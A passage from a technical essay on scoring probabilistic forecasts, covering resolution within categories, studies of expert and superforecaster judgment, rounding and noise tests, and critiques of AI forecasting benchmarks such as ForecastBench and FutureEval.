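Pooled scores can even rank two forecasters in the wrong order for a user who knows the category rates. Suppose a second forecaster ignores the categories but knows something about individual ministers and teams. In each category, it gives 50 questions a 20% chance and the other 50 a 40% chance. None of the 50 ministers given 20% resign, and 10 of the 50 given 40% do. The home side wins 20 of the 50 matches given 20% and 30 of the 50 given 40%.

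| Forecaster | Pooled Brier score | Pooled resolution | Pooled AUC | Average resolution within categories | Average AUC within categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category rates only | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20% or 40% in both categories | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Both kinds of knowledge combined | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

The second forecaster looks worse on every pooled measure, but unlike the first, it can tell one minister from another. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall but wrong by 20 percentage points within each category. A user who knows the category rates can correct the forecasts to 0%, 20%, 40% or 60%, which gives the results in the last row.

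Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show how easily weather forecasters can mistake differences in climate for forecasting skill. They imagine two small islands, one warmer than the other, where nobody can predict the weather. The best available forecast of whether the temperature will be above zero is therefore each island's climatological frequency. Yet three standard scores computed on the pooled data all show skill, and the apparent skill grows as the difference between the climates increases. If one island's average temperature is one standard deviation above zero and the other's is one below, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the first and 16% on the second. A forecaster who states those two numbers has a pooled skill score of 0.47.

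The effect is also large in real data. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of whether at least 5 mm of rain or snow would fall in a day at locations across the United States, using the score that Gilbert had proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations. It fell to about 0.28 when they sorted locations into six groups by how often such days occur, scored each group and averaged the results.

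Pooling can also hide failure on rare events. In another of their simulations, forecasts were useless for the first island (a Gilbert score of about 0) and good for the second (about 0.53). The event happened on about 2% of days on the first island and 26% on the second. Although both islands had the same number of days, the pooled score was 0.50, because more than 98% of the correct "yes" forecasts came from the second. A model that is good at predicting common events and useless at predicting rare ones could also get a good pooled score.

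### Computing resolution within groups

The remedy is to compute resolution in each category separately and average the results, weighting each category by its number of questions. The evaluator should also report each category's resolution, since the same value can be a different share of the maximum. In the example, a resolution of 0.01 is 11% of the maximum for the ministers and 4% for the matches.

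Alternatively, Hamill and Juras suggest redefining the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. For questions about prices or case counts, an evaluator can set each threshold at the median of that quantity's past changes. They also recommend running the climatological forecast through the scoring software to check that it gets zero skill. For a mixed question set, the equivalent test forecast gives only the category rates.

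Smaller groups bring back the problem of chance resolution. If the evaluator splits 200 questions into 20 categories of ten, each with a base rate of 30%, a forecaster that assigns two probability values at random has an expected within-category resolution of 0.21/9 = 0.023. That is more than twice the real signal in the table. A few broad categories, fixed before the outcomes are known, are safer than many narrow ones. For the permutation test, the evaluator should shuffle outcomes only within categories, so that the differences between categories are preserved and the forecaster gets no credit for knowing them.

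It is slightly unfair to call the pooled skill false if the model inferred the category rates itself. Barnston (2010) reports that part of the skill of a set of seasonal temperature forecasts came from correctly raising the probability of warm seasons as the climate warmed. Whether that counts as skill depends on what the user already knew. Siegert notes that evaluators can choose the reference forecast more flexibly than most people realise, so they can report the gain from category rates separately from the gain within categories. The gain within categories shows whether the model did more than a lookup table of category rates would.

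### Deciding whether low spread is a fault

A constant forecast can be the right answer when no evidence distinguishes the questions, as might happen when they ask whether each of 200 shares will rise tomorrow. To find out whether this is true of a model's questions, the evaluator needs to compare its forecasts with another forecaster's on the same questions.

Suppose a model assigns 30% to all 200 questions, and a prediction market prices half of them at 25% and half at 35%. If the market is calibrated, its resolution is 0.05² = 0.0025. The model's Brier score is then 0.0025 worse than the market's, so giving every question the same probability is at most a small fault. If the market instead separates the questions as well as forecaster C, with a resolution of 0.06, the model missed large differences between them. A wide spread of market prices alone is not evidence against the model.

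Few models give exactly the same forecast for every question, so the evaluator should also look at groups of questions that received the same forecast. If the market separates likely events from unlikely ones among the questions that the model put at 30%, the market contains information that the model's forecasts lack.

The choice of comparison determines what a gap means:

- **A market or a crowd** can show that someone had evidence, but not that the model had access to it. The evaluator should record the price at the moment the model answers, and the comparison becomes circular if the model can look the price up and copy it.
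- **A simple statistical model** fitted on earlier questions, with the same inputs as the AI system, can show that the evidence was in those inputs and that the system failed to use it.
- **Another language model** with the same prompt is a similar check, though it may have learned more during training.

We can do a check of the last kind with the Polymarket questions in the first section. Even the worst of the four Claude models beat the constant forecast by 0.024, so its resolution must have been at least 0.024. Qwen2.5-32B, which saw the same question text, barely beat the constant. We therefore can't blame Qwen's poor score on events that nobody could predict, although some of the difference may come from what the models learned in training or from Qwen's calibration.

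If no comparison forecaster beats the constant forecast, the events may be unpredictable, or the other forecasters may have missed the same evidence as the AI system. The result is even less informative if the set of events is too small to reveal modest resolution.

The evaluator can also ask the questions again closer to their resolution dates. A forecast for next season should stay nearer to climatology than a forecast for tomorrow, because forecasters know less about next season. A model that gives a probability of 30% a year before an election and still gives 30% the night before, with the final polls in its prompt, is not using the available evidence.

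### Where the analogy with weather is weak

Weather forecasters face the same question over and over. Finley made 2,803 forecasts in three months, and the study of American rain and snow covered 25 winters. There is no comparable record for whether a particular government will fall, so the evaluator has to calculate a historical rate from past cases they judge to be similar. The rate for all governments differs from the rate for coalition governments or for governments that have just lost a vote, so how far a forecast is from the baseline depends on which group the evaluator chooses.

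Luck also matters more when there are few independent events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 who expects an even presidential race and must answer many questions about American politics in 2025. The forecaster could pick a winner and base every answer on that guess. If every answer depended on the election, this strategy would have an even chance of a Brier score of 0 or 1, while an honest 50% on each question would score 0.25 for certain. Guessing gives a worse expected score but a better chance of topping the rankings. It would almost certainly lose over thousands of separate days of weather.

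Weather forecasters also forecast every day, including uneventful days, whereas people choose which questions to put in a forecasting set. Paleka and colleagues point out that news reports more often cover events that happened than events that didn't, which biases questions written from the news. Selecting only questions that have already resolved also biases a set. If someone asked in 2024 whether an event would happen by 2030, a set of resolved questions compiled in 2025 can include that question only if the answer is already certain, which for many events means that the event has happened. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early in this way.

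These habits create hidden categories with different base rates, and a model can gain pooled resolution by recognising them. On one set of yes-or-no questions generated from news, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy by exploiting such shortcuts. An evaluator can build a baseline by training a simple classifier on the wording of earlier questions. If a forecasting model can't beat this baseline, its resolution may have little to do with knowledge of the world.

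Base rates change in both weather and AI forecasting, but the climate usually changes slowly, while a question set can change as soon as its authors take up a new subject. If the share of yes answers falls from 45% to 30%, a constant forecast at the old rate scores 0.0225 worse than one at the new rate. A model that switches to the new rate will beat the historical baseline by that much even if it gives every question the same probability. If the two periods are pooled, a model that forecasts 45% throughout the first and 30% throughout the second has resolution overall, because the periods form two categories with different base rates, but it has none within either period.

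## Tests taken from the study of expert forecasters

Questions about wars, treaties and elections have no long-run average. Psychologists who study political experts had to find ways to score forecasts on these questions long before anyone asked language models the same questions.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave experts separate scores for calibration and discrimination, which correspond to the calibration penalty and resolution. Dividing resolution by the uncertainty term gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) puts this share at about 20% for Tetlock's best forecasters.

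The gains and losses from caution depend on how an expert applies it, and separate scores for calibration and resolution let an evaluator see them. Forecaster E sorts the 200 questions into the same two groups as forecaster C, but says 2% and 98% where C says 10% and 60%. If E moved each forecast halfway to the base rate of 30%, to 16% and 64%, its calibration penalty would fall from 0.0616 to 0.0028. Its resolution would stay at 0.060 because the groups wouldn't change. C is already calibrated, so the same move would raise its penalty from 0 to 0.015.

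Experts can also be cautious by giving the same probability to questions they could tell apart. Suppose C gave 60% to only 40 of its 80 likelier questions and 22.5% to the other 160 questions. If 24 of the 40 and 36 of the 160 resolved yes, C would still be perfectly calibrated, but its resolution would fall to 0.0225.

Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who see events through one specialism or big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes tend to forecast better, according to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*. They also made less extreme forecasts, but caution alone doesn't explain their lead. Tetlock found that they did better on discrimination as well as calibration, and moving forecasts towards the base rate can't improve discrimination.

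### Intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian intelligence unit, written between 2005 and 2011. The analysts used only nine probabilities: 0%, 10%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 75%, 90% and 100%. The Brier score was 0.074, which is the uncertainty term (0.240) plus the calibration penalty (0.016) minus the resolution (0.182). The forecasts therefore explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, and nine values were enough for excellent discrimination (AUC 0.94).

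The analysts were underconfident. Stretching their forecasts away from 50% cut the calibration penalty to about 0.002. A version that used only the unit's own probabilities did nearly as well, although it merged 10% with 0% and 90% with 100%, leaving seven values.

The gap between 76% and Tetlock's 20% doesn't measure skill alone, because the two groups answered different questions. Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numeric forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. Including those forecasts, with partial scores, raised the Brier score to 0.090. A later study of 2,013 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found very good discrimination, and no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for it.

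*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports the opposite problem among researchers who run clinical trials. Like forecaster E, the investigators could tell likely successes from likely failures but gave them the wrong probabilities. Their forecasts of whether a trial would achieve its main outcome had an AUC of 0.77, but their Brier score was 0.25, no better than a constant forecast at the base rate. The average forecast was 60%, while 43% of the trials succeeded.

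### Superforecasters

The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It recruited volunteers for geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers two years of the tournaments, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. Differences in skill between participants were surprisingly consistent over time.

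At the end of each year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their scores didn't fall back towards the average in either of the next two years, as they should have if the forecasters had simply been lucky. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) gives the superforecasters' average Brier score as 0.093, against 0.189 for untrained people working alone.

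### Comparing yes questions with no questions

Murphy's resolution requires groups of questions that share a forecast, and chance inflates it when the groups are small. The psychologist J. Frank Yates published a split in 1982 that needs no groups:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + (p̄ − b)² + variance of forecasts − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes,

where b is the base rate and p̄ is the average forecast. It is the formula for a single bin, applied to the whole set of questions.

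The last two terms are easier to interpret after one more step. The slope is the average forecast on questions that resolved yes minus the average forecast on questions that resolved no. The scatter is the variance of the forecasts within the yes questions and within the no questions, weighted by the share of each. The covariance equals slope × b(1 − b), and the variance equals slope² × b(1 − b) + scatter. Substituting these gives

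Brier score = b(1 − b)(1 − slope)² + (p̄ − b)² + scatter.

The table applies this to four of the forecasters from the section on Murphy's identity. Forecaster A always says 30%, and D uses ten values unrelated to the outcomes.

| Forecaster | Average on yes questions | Average on no questions | Slope | (p̄ − b)² | Scatter | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
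| C | 50% | 21% | 0.29 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.150 |
| D | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| E | 79% | 24% | 0.55 | 0.011 | 0.158 | 0.212 |

A and D both have a slope of zero, so neither gives higher forecasts, on average, to events that happen. They differ in scatter, because A always gives the same forecast while D's forecasts vary in ways unrelated to the outcomes.

Some scatter is unavoidable, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster like C. Of its 80 forecasts of 60%, 32 are on events that don't happen, which spreads out its forecasts on the no questions. A larger slope doesn't necessarily mean better sorting. E's slope is nearly twice C's, although both sort the questions identically, because exaggerating every forecast widens the gap between the averages. For a calibrated forecaster, the slope equals resolution divided by the uncertainty term, so C's slope is 0.060/0.21 = 0.29.

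When an evaluator shuffles the outcomes, the slope averages zero no matter how many different values the forecaster uses. It still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.044 for D's forecasts on 200 questions. Like AUC, the slope doesn't measure information that isn't in the order of the forecasts.

### The rounding test

An expert who says 37% may have no more reason for it than for 40%. The rounding test checks whether such fine distinctions carry information:

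1. Calculate the Brier score of the original forecasts.
2. Divide the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins and replace each forecast with the midpoint of its bin.
3. Calculate the Brier score again.
4. Repeat with fewer and fewer bins, and note where the score becomes clearly worse.

Friedman and colleagues ran this test on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 members of the Good Judgment Project made on 380 yes-or-no questions. They wanted to know whether intelligence agencies lose information by using phrases such as "likely" instead of numbers. Seven bins correspond to a standard list of such phrases, three bins to low, moderate and high confidence, and two bins to wording such as "we judge", which means only that something is probably true. The researchers used the question as the unit of analysis because forecasts on the same question are related. The table gives the median increase in the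 Brier score.

| Group | Average Brier score before rounding | 7 bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding worsened the best forecasters' scores the most. Percentages exaggerate the difference between them and other forecasters, because a small error is a large share of a very low score. A forecast of 2% on an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 25% raises that to 0.0625. But superforecasters' scores also worsened when Friedman and colleagues rounded only forecasts near the middle of the scale. With seven bins, the median change was just 1%.

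They also measured each person's threshold, the smallest number of bins at which the median loss was not statistically significant. The threshold averaged 11.3 bins for superforecasters. Training in probability raised it, while education and numeracy made almost no difference. It also rose with the number of questions a person answered, partly because more data make small losses easier to detect. An evaluator therefore can't compare a model's threshold on 200 questions with one from a much larger set.

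People also favor round numbers. In the tournament data, 74% of forecasts were multiples of five, compared with 89% to 97% of the confidence ratings that Dai and Wang collected from language models.

### Rounding forecasts that already use few values

Rounding forecasts to the midpoints of bins can worsen a Brier score even when the forecasts contain no information. With three bins, forecaster A's 30% becomes 16.7%, and its score worsens by 8.5%. With two bins it becomes 25%, and the score worsens by only 1.2%. A's forecasts didn't distinguish between questions to begin with, so both changes come from moving its probability away from the base rate. Rounding can improve overconfident forecasters' scores for a similar reason, since it makes their most extreme forecasts less extreme.

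Replacing each forecast with its bin's average forecast, instead of the bin's midpoint, avoids most of this problem. Friedman and colleagues tried a similar variation and got similar results. The table uses bin averages and adds the better-informed version of C, whose forecasts are 10%, 40% and 80%.

| Bins | A | C | C with three values | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.210 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.333 |
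| 5 | 0.210 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.330 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.250 |

The three-value version of C gets worse with two bins, because its 10% and 40% forecasts fall into the same bin even though those questions come true at different rates. D improves at every step, because rounding removes variation that was only adding error.

C's score doesn't change until rounding merges its two values. C might have known enough to split its 80 likelier questions further, but rounding can't recover a distinction that the forecaster never stated. For a model that uses only a few values, the test can show whether the differences between those values matter, but finding out what finer answers would have added requires a comparison with another forecaster.

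### Adding noise instead of rounding

The forum post *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* objects to rounding because it can improve small sets of forecasts by luck, and because it treats the step from 96% to 99.99% like a step of the same size near 50%. The post instead proposes converting each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), adding random noise and rescoring. It measures precision by the width of noise that worsens the log score by a fixed amount (0.01 in the post), so a smaller width means more precise forecasts. Four collections of human forecasts gave similar widths, between 1.2 and 1.5.

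One reader doubted whether the results would look any different for perfectly calibrated forecasts. The algebra supports that doubt. If x is a forecast's log-odds and o is the outcome, its log loss is

ln(1 + eˣ) − o × x.

The first term doesn't contain the outcome, and noise that averages zero leaves the second term unchanged on average. The expected loss from adding noise therefore depends only on the forecasts. Rounding has its faults, but its results do depend on the outcomes. On the 200 questions, adding noise gives widths of about 1.1 for A, 1.2 for D and 1.3 for C, so A, which never changes its answer, comes out as the most precise.

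### Bias, information and noise

Scatter comes partly from incomplete knowledge and partly from error. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates the two with a statistical model called BIN, which it explains with coin tosses.

Someone tosses two fair coins, and forecasters give the probability that both land heads. The base rate is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first coin says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The variance of these forecasts is 0.0625, and so is their covariance with the outcome, so all the variation is information. A second forecaster sees the first coin and an unrelated third coin, but mistakes the third for the second. This forecaster says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The covariance is still 0.0625, but the variance is 0.1875, and the difference of 0.125 is noise.

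The two forecasters have the same information but different resolution. Half of the events that the second forecaster puts at 100% happen, and so do a sixth of those it puts at 0%. Resolution falls from 0.0625 to 0.021 because the irrelevant coin puts some likely cases in the same group as unlikely ones. Low resolution can therefore mean that a forecaster has little information, or that noise in its forecasts is hiding the information it has.

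Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which ties bias and noise together, so the full model uses an unbounded scale. Each event has a hidden score Z*, with a variance of 1, and happens if Z* is positive. The forecaster forms its own impression Z of that score:

- bias = average of Z − average of Z*
- information = covariance of Z and Z*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete)
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*.

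The stated probability is Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Satopää and colleagues estimate bias, information and noise for two groups of forecasters at once. They start by treating all plausible values as equally likely, then use simulation to find which values fit the forecasts and outcomes. To calculate how much each quantity contributes to the difference in Brier score between the groups, they change the quantities one at a time from one group's values to the other's. Each contribution depends on the order of the changes, so they average over all six orders.

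The method assumes that Z and Z* follow normal distributions, that forecasters within a group are interchangeable, and that events are independent with the same base rate. It also assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. A forecaster who knew that one of its two coins might be irrelevant would give less extreme probabilities, and its forecasts would look like those of someone with less information and no noise.

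On 140 tournament questions, 30 days before they resolved, superforecasters compared with untrained individuals as follows:

| Measure | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Lower noise accounted for a 23.5% reduction in the untrained group's Brier score, lower bias for a 15.0% reduction, and more information for an 8.1% reduction. Training individuals in probability reduced noise from 0.91 to 0.70 and left information unchanged at 0.34.

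However, Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise, along with random error, and use "bias" only for forecasts that are too high or too low overall. By the coin-toss measure, forecaster E has noise of 0.106 and C has none, even though E's forecasts contain no random error and are simply too extreme. The superforecasters may therefore have had less noise partly because they exaggerated less.

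The normal distributions are a particular problem for degenerate forecasts because they imply forecasts that vary smoothly, whereas a collapsed model may give only two or three numbers. Satopää and colleagues found that the estimates held up with more extreme values and some dependence between events, but neither condition resembles forecasts concentrated on a few values.

### Asking a model many times

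Yates's split and the rounding test need only forecasts and outcomes, so they work on language models unchanged. The BIN model is in one way better suited to language models than to people. An evaluator can ask a model the same question 50 times in separate sessions and, before the question resolves, measure how much its answers vary, whereas a person asked twice remembers the first answer. Rollouts of one model with one prompt are also interchangeable, which is only roughly true of volunteers with different knowledge.

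Averaging repeated answers can also reveal information hidden by noise. Suppose the second coin-toss forecaster answered many times, with the same relevant coin but a new irrelevant one each time. Its average answer would approach 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and its resolution would return to 0.0625. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging helps among human forecasters almost entirely by reducing noise. The Good Judgment Project also pushed its averages towards 0% or 100%.

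But copies of a model share their training and usually their prompt, so they also share errors. If every copy sees the same irrelevant coin, all the copies give the same wrong answer and averaging changes nothing. If each answer has noise with variance v, and the noise in any two answers has correlation r, the noise variance of an average of m answers is

v × [r + (1 − r)/m].

If the noise in one answer has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, averaging ten independent answers reduces it to 3.2 points. Averaging ten answers whose noise has a pairwise correlation of 0.6 reduces it only to 8.0 points, and adding more such answers cannot bring it below 7.7.

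The variation between rollouts doesn't reveal this correlation. Answers that agree closely may share good evidence or the same mistake, and the BIN model's measure of similarity between forecasters doesn't distinguish them either. Changing irrelevant details, such as the wording of the question or the order of the news articles in the prompt, can expose some shared noise before the outcomes are known. Errors from training will remain, and the evaluator can find them only by comparing the averaged forecasts with the outcomes.

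## How far AI forecasts of real events show the fault

Most published results on real events are average scores, which rarely show whether an AI system's forecasts were degenerate. In an early example from 2023, Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in a live forecasting tournament. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's summary, GPT-4's forecasts on yes-or-no questions were not significantly better than assigning 50% to every question.

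GPT-4 may have separated the questions but been overconfident, like forecaster E, rather than answering 50% each time. E makes very large errors on a minority of questions, so its average score is noisy, and an evaluator would need about 840 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a constant 50% forecast. For forecaster C, which sorts the questions equally well but is calibrated, about 35 would be enough.

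In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi and colleagues combined news searches with structured reasoning and came close to the accuracy of a human crowd. One author remarked that the models avoided probabilities below 5%. A model that does this can't distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 4% one, but its Brier score barely worsens. If an event has a 1% chance and the model forecasts 5%, its expected Brier score is worse by only 0.04² = 0.0016, while its expected log loss rises by 44%, from 0.056 to 0.081.

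### Metaculus's tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI forecasting systems, or "bots". In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on the platform, answered 99 of the same questions. The bots did not see the professionals' forecasts.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compares the professionals with a team of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The score for a question is 100 × ln(x/y), where x and y are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals, respectively, gave to what happened. The last row of the table comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its approximate interval is calculated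 from the p-value of 0.935.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

These scores are differences in log score, so they can be compared with the loss from a constant forecast. A forecaster that always states the base rate loses, on average, 100 times the mutual information of a calibrated opponent, which is 14.7 points per question against forecaster C. In spring 2026 the bot team lost to the professionals by 2.51 points per question on the 63 yes-or-no questions. If the team had always given the base rate, a margin that small would mean the professionals knew almost nothing about individual questions. The best bots of 2026, taken together,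 were therefore almost certainly not giving constant forecasts.

The earlier seasons are harder to interpret. In Q2 2025 the bot team lost 14.8 points on yes-or-no questions, almost exactly what a constant forecast would lose to C, but an overconfident team that separated likely events from unlikely ones well could have lost as much.

The close results also come only from the strongest bots. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. Some of the weaker bots may have given nearly constant forecasts, but their scores alone can't show whether they did.

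When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, it said the scoring would evaluate "accuracy, calibration, and discrimination". The spring analysis ranks bots by their accuracy relative to other forecasters and doesn't report resolution, forecast spread or distinct-value counts. But it links to all the bots' forecasts, so other researchers could calculate these measures. Metaculus's own bots forecast each question five times and submit an aggregate, so a count of the submitted values could differ from a count of the model's own answers.

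The prompt for these bots may also affect the spread of their forecasts. It includes a sentence saying that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". A model that applied this advice too strongly would give low probabilities to nearly everything and still get a respectable score, because 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved no. Wilson doesn't report a test of the prompt without that sentence.

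The gap between bots and professional forecasters is so narrow that small habits can matter. If an event has a 1% chance and a professional forecasts 1% while a bot forecasts 5%, the bot scores about 2.5 points lower on average. That equals the bots' whole average deficit on yes-or-no questions in spring 2026, although only some questions have such extreme probabilities. Nobody has published evidence that the leading bots still avoid low probabilities.

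### The standing on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, the elite forecasters from Tetlock's tournaments. Each round has 250 "market" questions, from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and 250 "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic databases. The leaderboard adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to an index:

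Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score).

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one that always says 50% gets 50.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still led the best language model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had changed its position, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), a post by Lightning Rod, a company that works on AI forecasting, reported that the superforecasters' median forecast was still first overall on 6 July, with an index of 69.3. On market questions alone, an AI system called Cassi led the superforecasters by 76.6 to 75.6 on 11 August.

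That lead is well within sampling error, and the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from Cassi's. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing new AI systems with such an old human baseline. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, also concludes that nobody had tested claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out leaked answers or noise.

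ForecastBench, like FutureEval, ranks forecasters by accuracy and does not report resolution, spread or value counts on its leaderboard. But it publishes the forecasts, which a pseudonymous researcher has used to examine how much of the accuracy on market questions comes from the market.

### Resolution borrowed from a market price

ForecastBench's tournament prompts for market questions include a recent price from the source market. Suppose a model has only the base rate of 30% to go on, but its prompt includes forecaster C's forecasts of 10% and 60%. If the model copies them, it gets C's resolution of 0.060. If it instead gives forecasts halfway between the base rate and C's, 20% and 45%, its resolution is still 0.060, and its Brier score is 0.165. An evaluator who didn't know that the prompt included C's forecasts would conclude that the model could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

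*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 resolved market forecasts from ForecastBench to find out how much forecasters add to the market price. It includes an experiment in which ForecastBench ran its baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Providing the price raised the median run's index by 15.66 points and improved 29 of the 30 runs. The table lists Dominus's index values and the corresponding Brier scores on an average set of market questions.

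| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| Baseline models without the price (median) | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price (median) | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The price in the prompt, copied exactly | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 |

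Without the market price, the baseline models were hardly more accurate than a constant 50%. With it, they improved greatly but still did worse than if they had copied it. Most of their accuracy on market questions therefore came from the price in the prompt. As with GPT-4, this doesn't show that the models gave constant answers, and the median covers many runs, so it doesn't measure the newest models. In ForecastBench's original results, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite, the strongest models did much better than these baselines without seeing the crowd's forecasts. The best of them had a Brier score of 0.136 on market questions, compared with 0.122 for the best model that saw the forecasts.

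Dominus also tested 527 forecasters against the market, and 442 were significantly worse. After correcting for the number of tests, none was significantly better. The test used the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price "they were handed". The due-date price was ten days newer than the price in the prompt and more accurate by 0.0076 on the Brier score. A forecaster that copied the price in its prompt would therefore do worse than the market by that amount, and with enough questions the difference could be significant. The comparison with the older price is fairer, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than someone who copied it.

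Many entries closely resemble the market. Among forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the price. One of the top 30 entries was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. Good Judgment pointed to a model with a correlation of 0.994, which means a linear adjustment of the price accounts for all but 1.2% of the variance in its forecasts. Dominus warns that resemblance doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would tend to agree with a good market. The superforecasters saw prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

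Foresight Arena, the benchmark by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, handles the problem by scoring each forecaster's advantage over the market. On the same questions the uncertainty term cancels, so the advantage is

market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score = (forecaster's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's calibration penalty − forecaster's calibration penalty).

A forecaster that copies the market price has zero advantage over it, whatever the forecaster's resolution, and one that stays very close to the price can hardly ever be shown to add anything. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that if the market price is b, the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the advantage on a single question has a standard deviation of 2|b − p|√(q(1 − q)). Suppose a forecaster departs from the price by three percentage points on even-odds events, and its probabilities are correct every time.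 Its average advantage is 0.03² = 0.0009, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on each question. By their power formula, detecting that advantage would take about 6,900 questions.

A model can also have a low overall advantage when its forecasts contain information that the market price lacks, because overconfidence can still make its score worse than the market's. An evaluator can check for this by grouping questions that had the same price and calculating resolution within each group, as with the ministers and football matches in the section on baselines. The halfway copier would have zero resolution within each group.

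### Foresight Arena's simulated agents

*Foresight Arena* is one of the few works on AI forecasting that include a table of Murphy's terms for each agent. The table lists five agents with about 350 predictions each, but the predictions are simulated and the agents' names, taken from well-known language models, are placeholders. The results section states that a computer simulation generated the numbers, although the introduction describes a live evaluation and claims that all the numbers come from blockchain records. The table below replaces each model name with the rule that the simulated agent followed.

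| Simulated agent | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true probability, with error (1) | 0.0107 | 0.0653 | 0.1945 |
| Knows the true probability, with error (2) | 0.0123 | 0.0635 | 0.1954 |
| Knows the true probability, with error (3) | 0.0051 | 0.0587 | 0.1960 |
| Follows the market price, with noise (1) | 0.0086 | 0.0585 | 0.2010 |
| Follows the market price, with noise (2) | 0.0063 | 0.0477 | 0.2072 |
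| Market price | 0.0079 | 0.0581 | 0.1995 |
| Random numbers | 0.0959 | 0.0091 | 0.3384 |

The random agent's resolution of 0.0091 is a useful check on the method, because it is consistent with forecasts that contain no information. With ten bins, 350 questions and an uncertainty term of 0.25, such forecasts have an average resolution of 0.0064 by chance and exceed about 0.012 one time in 20.

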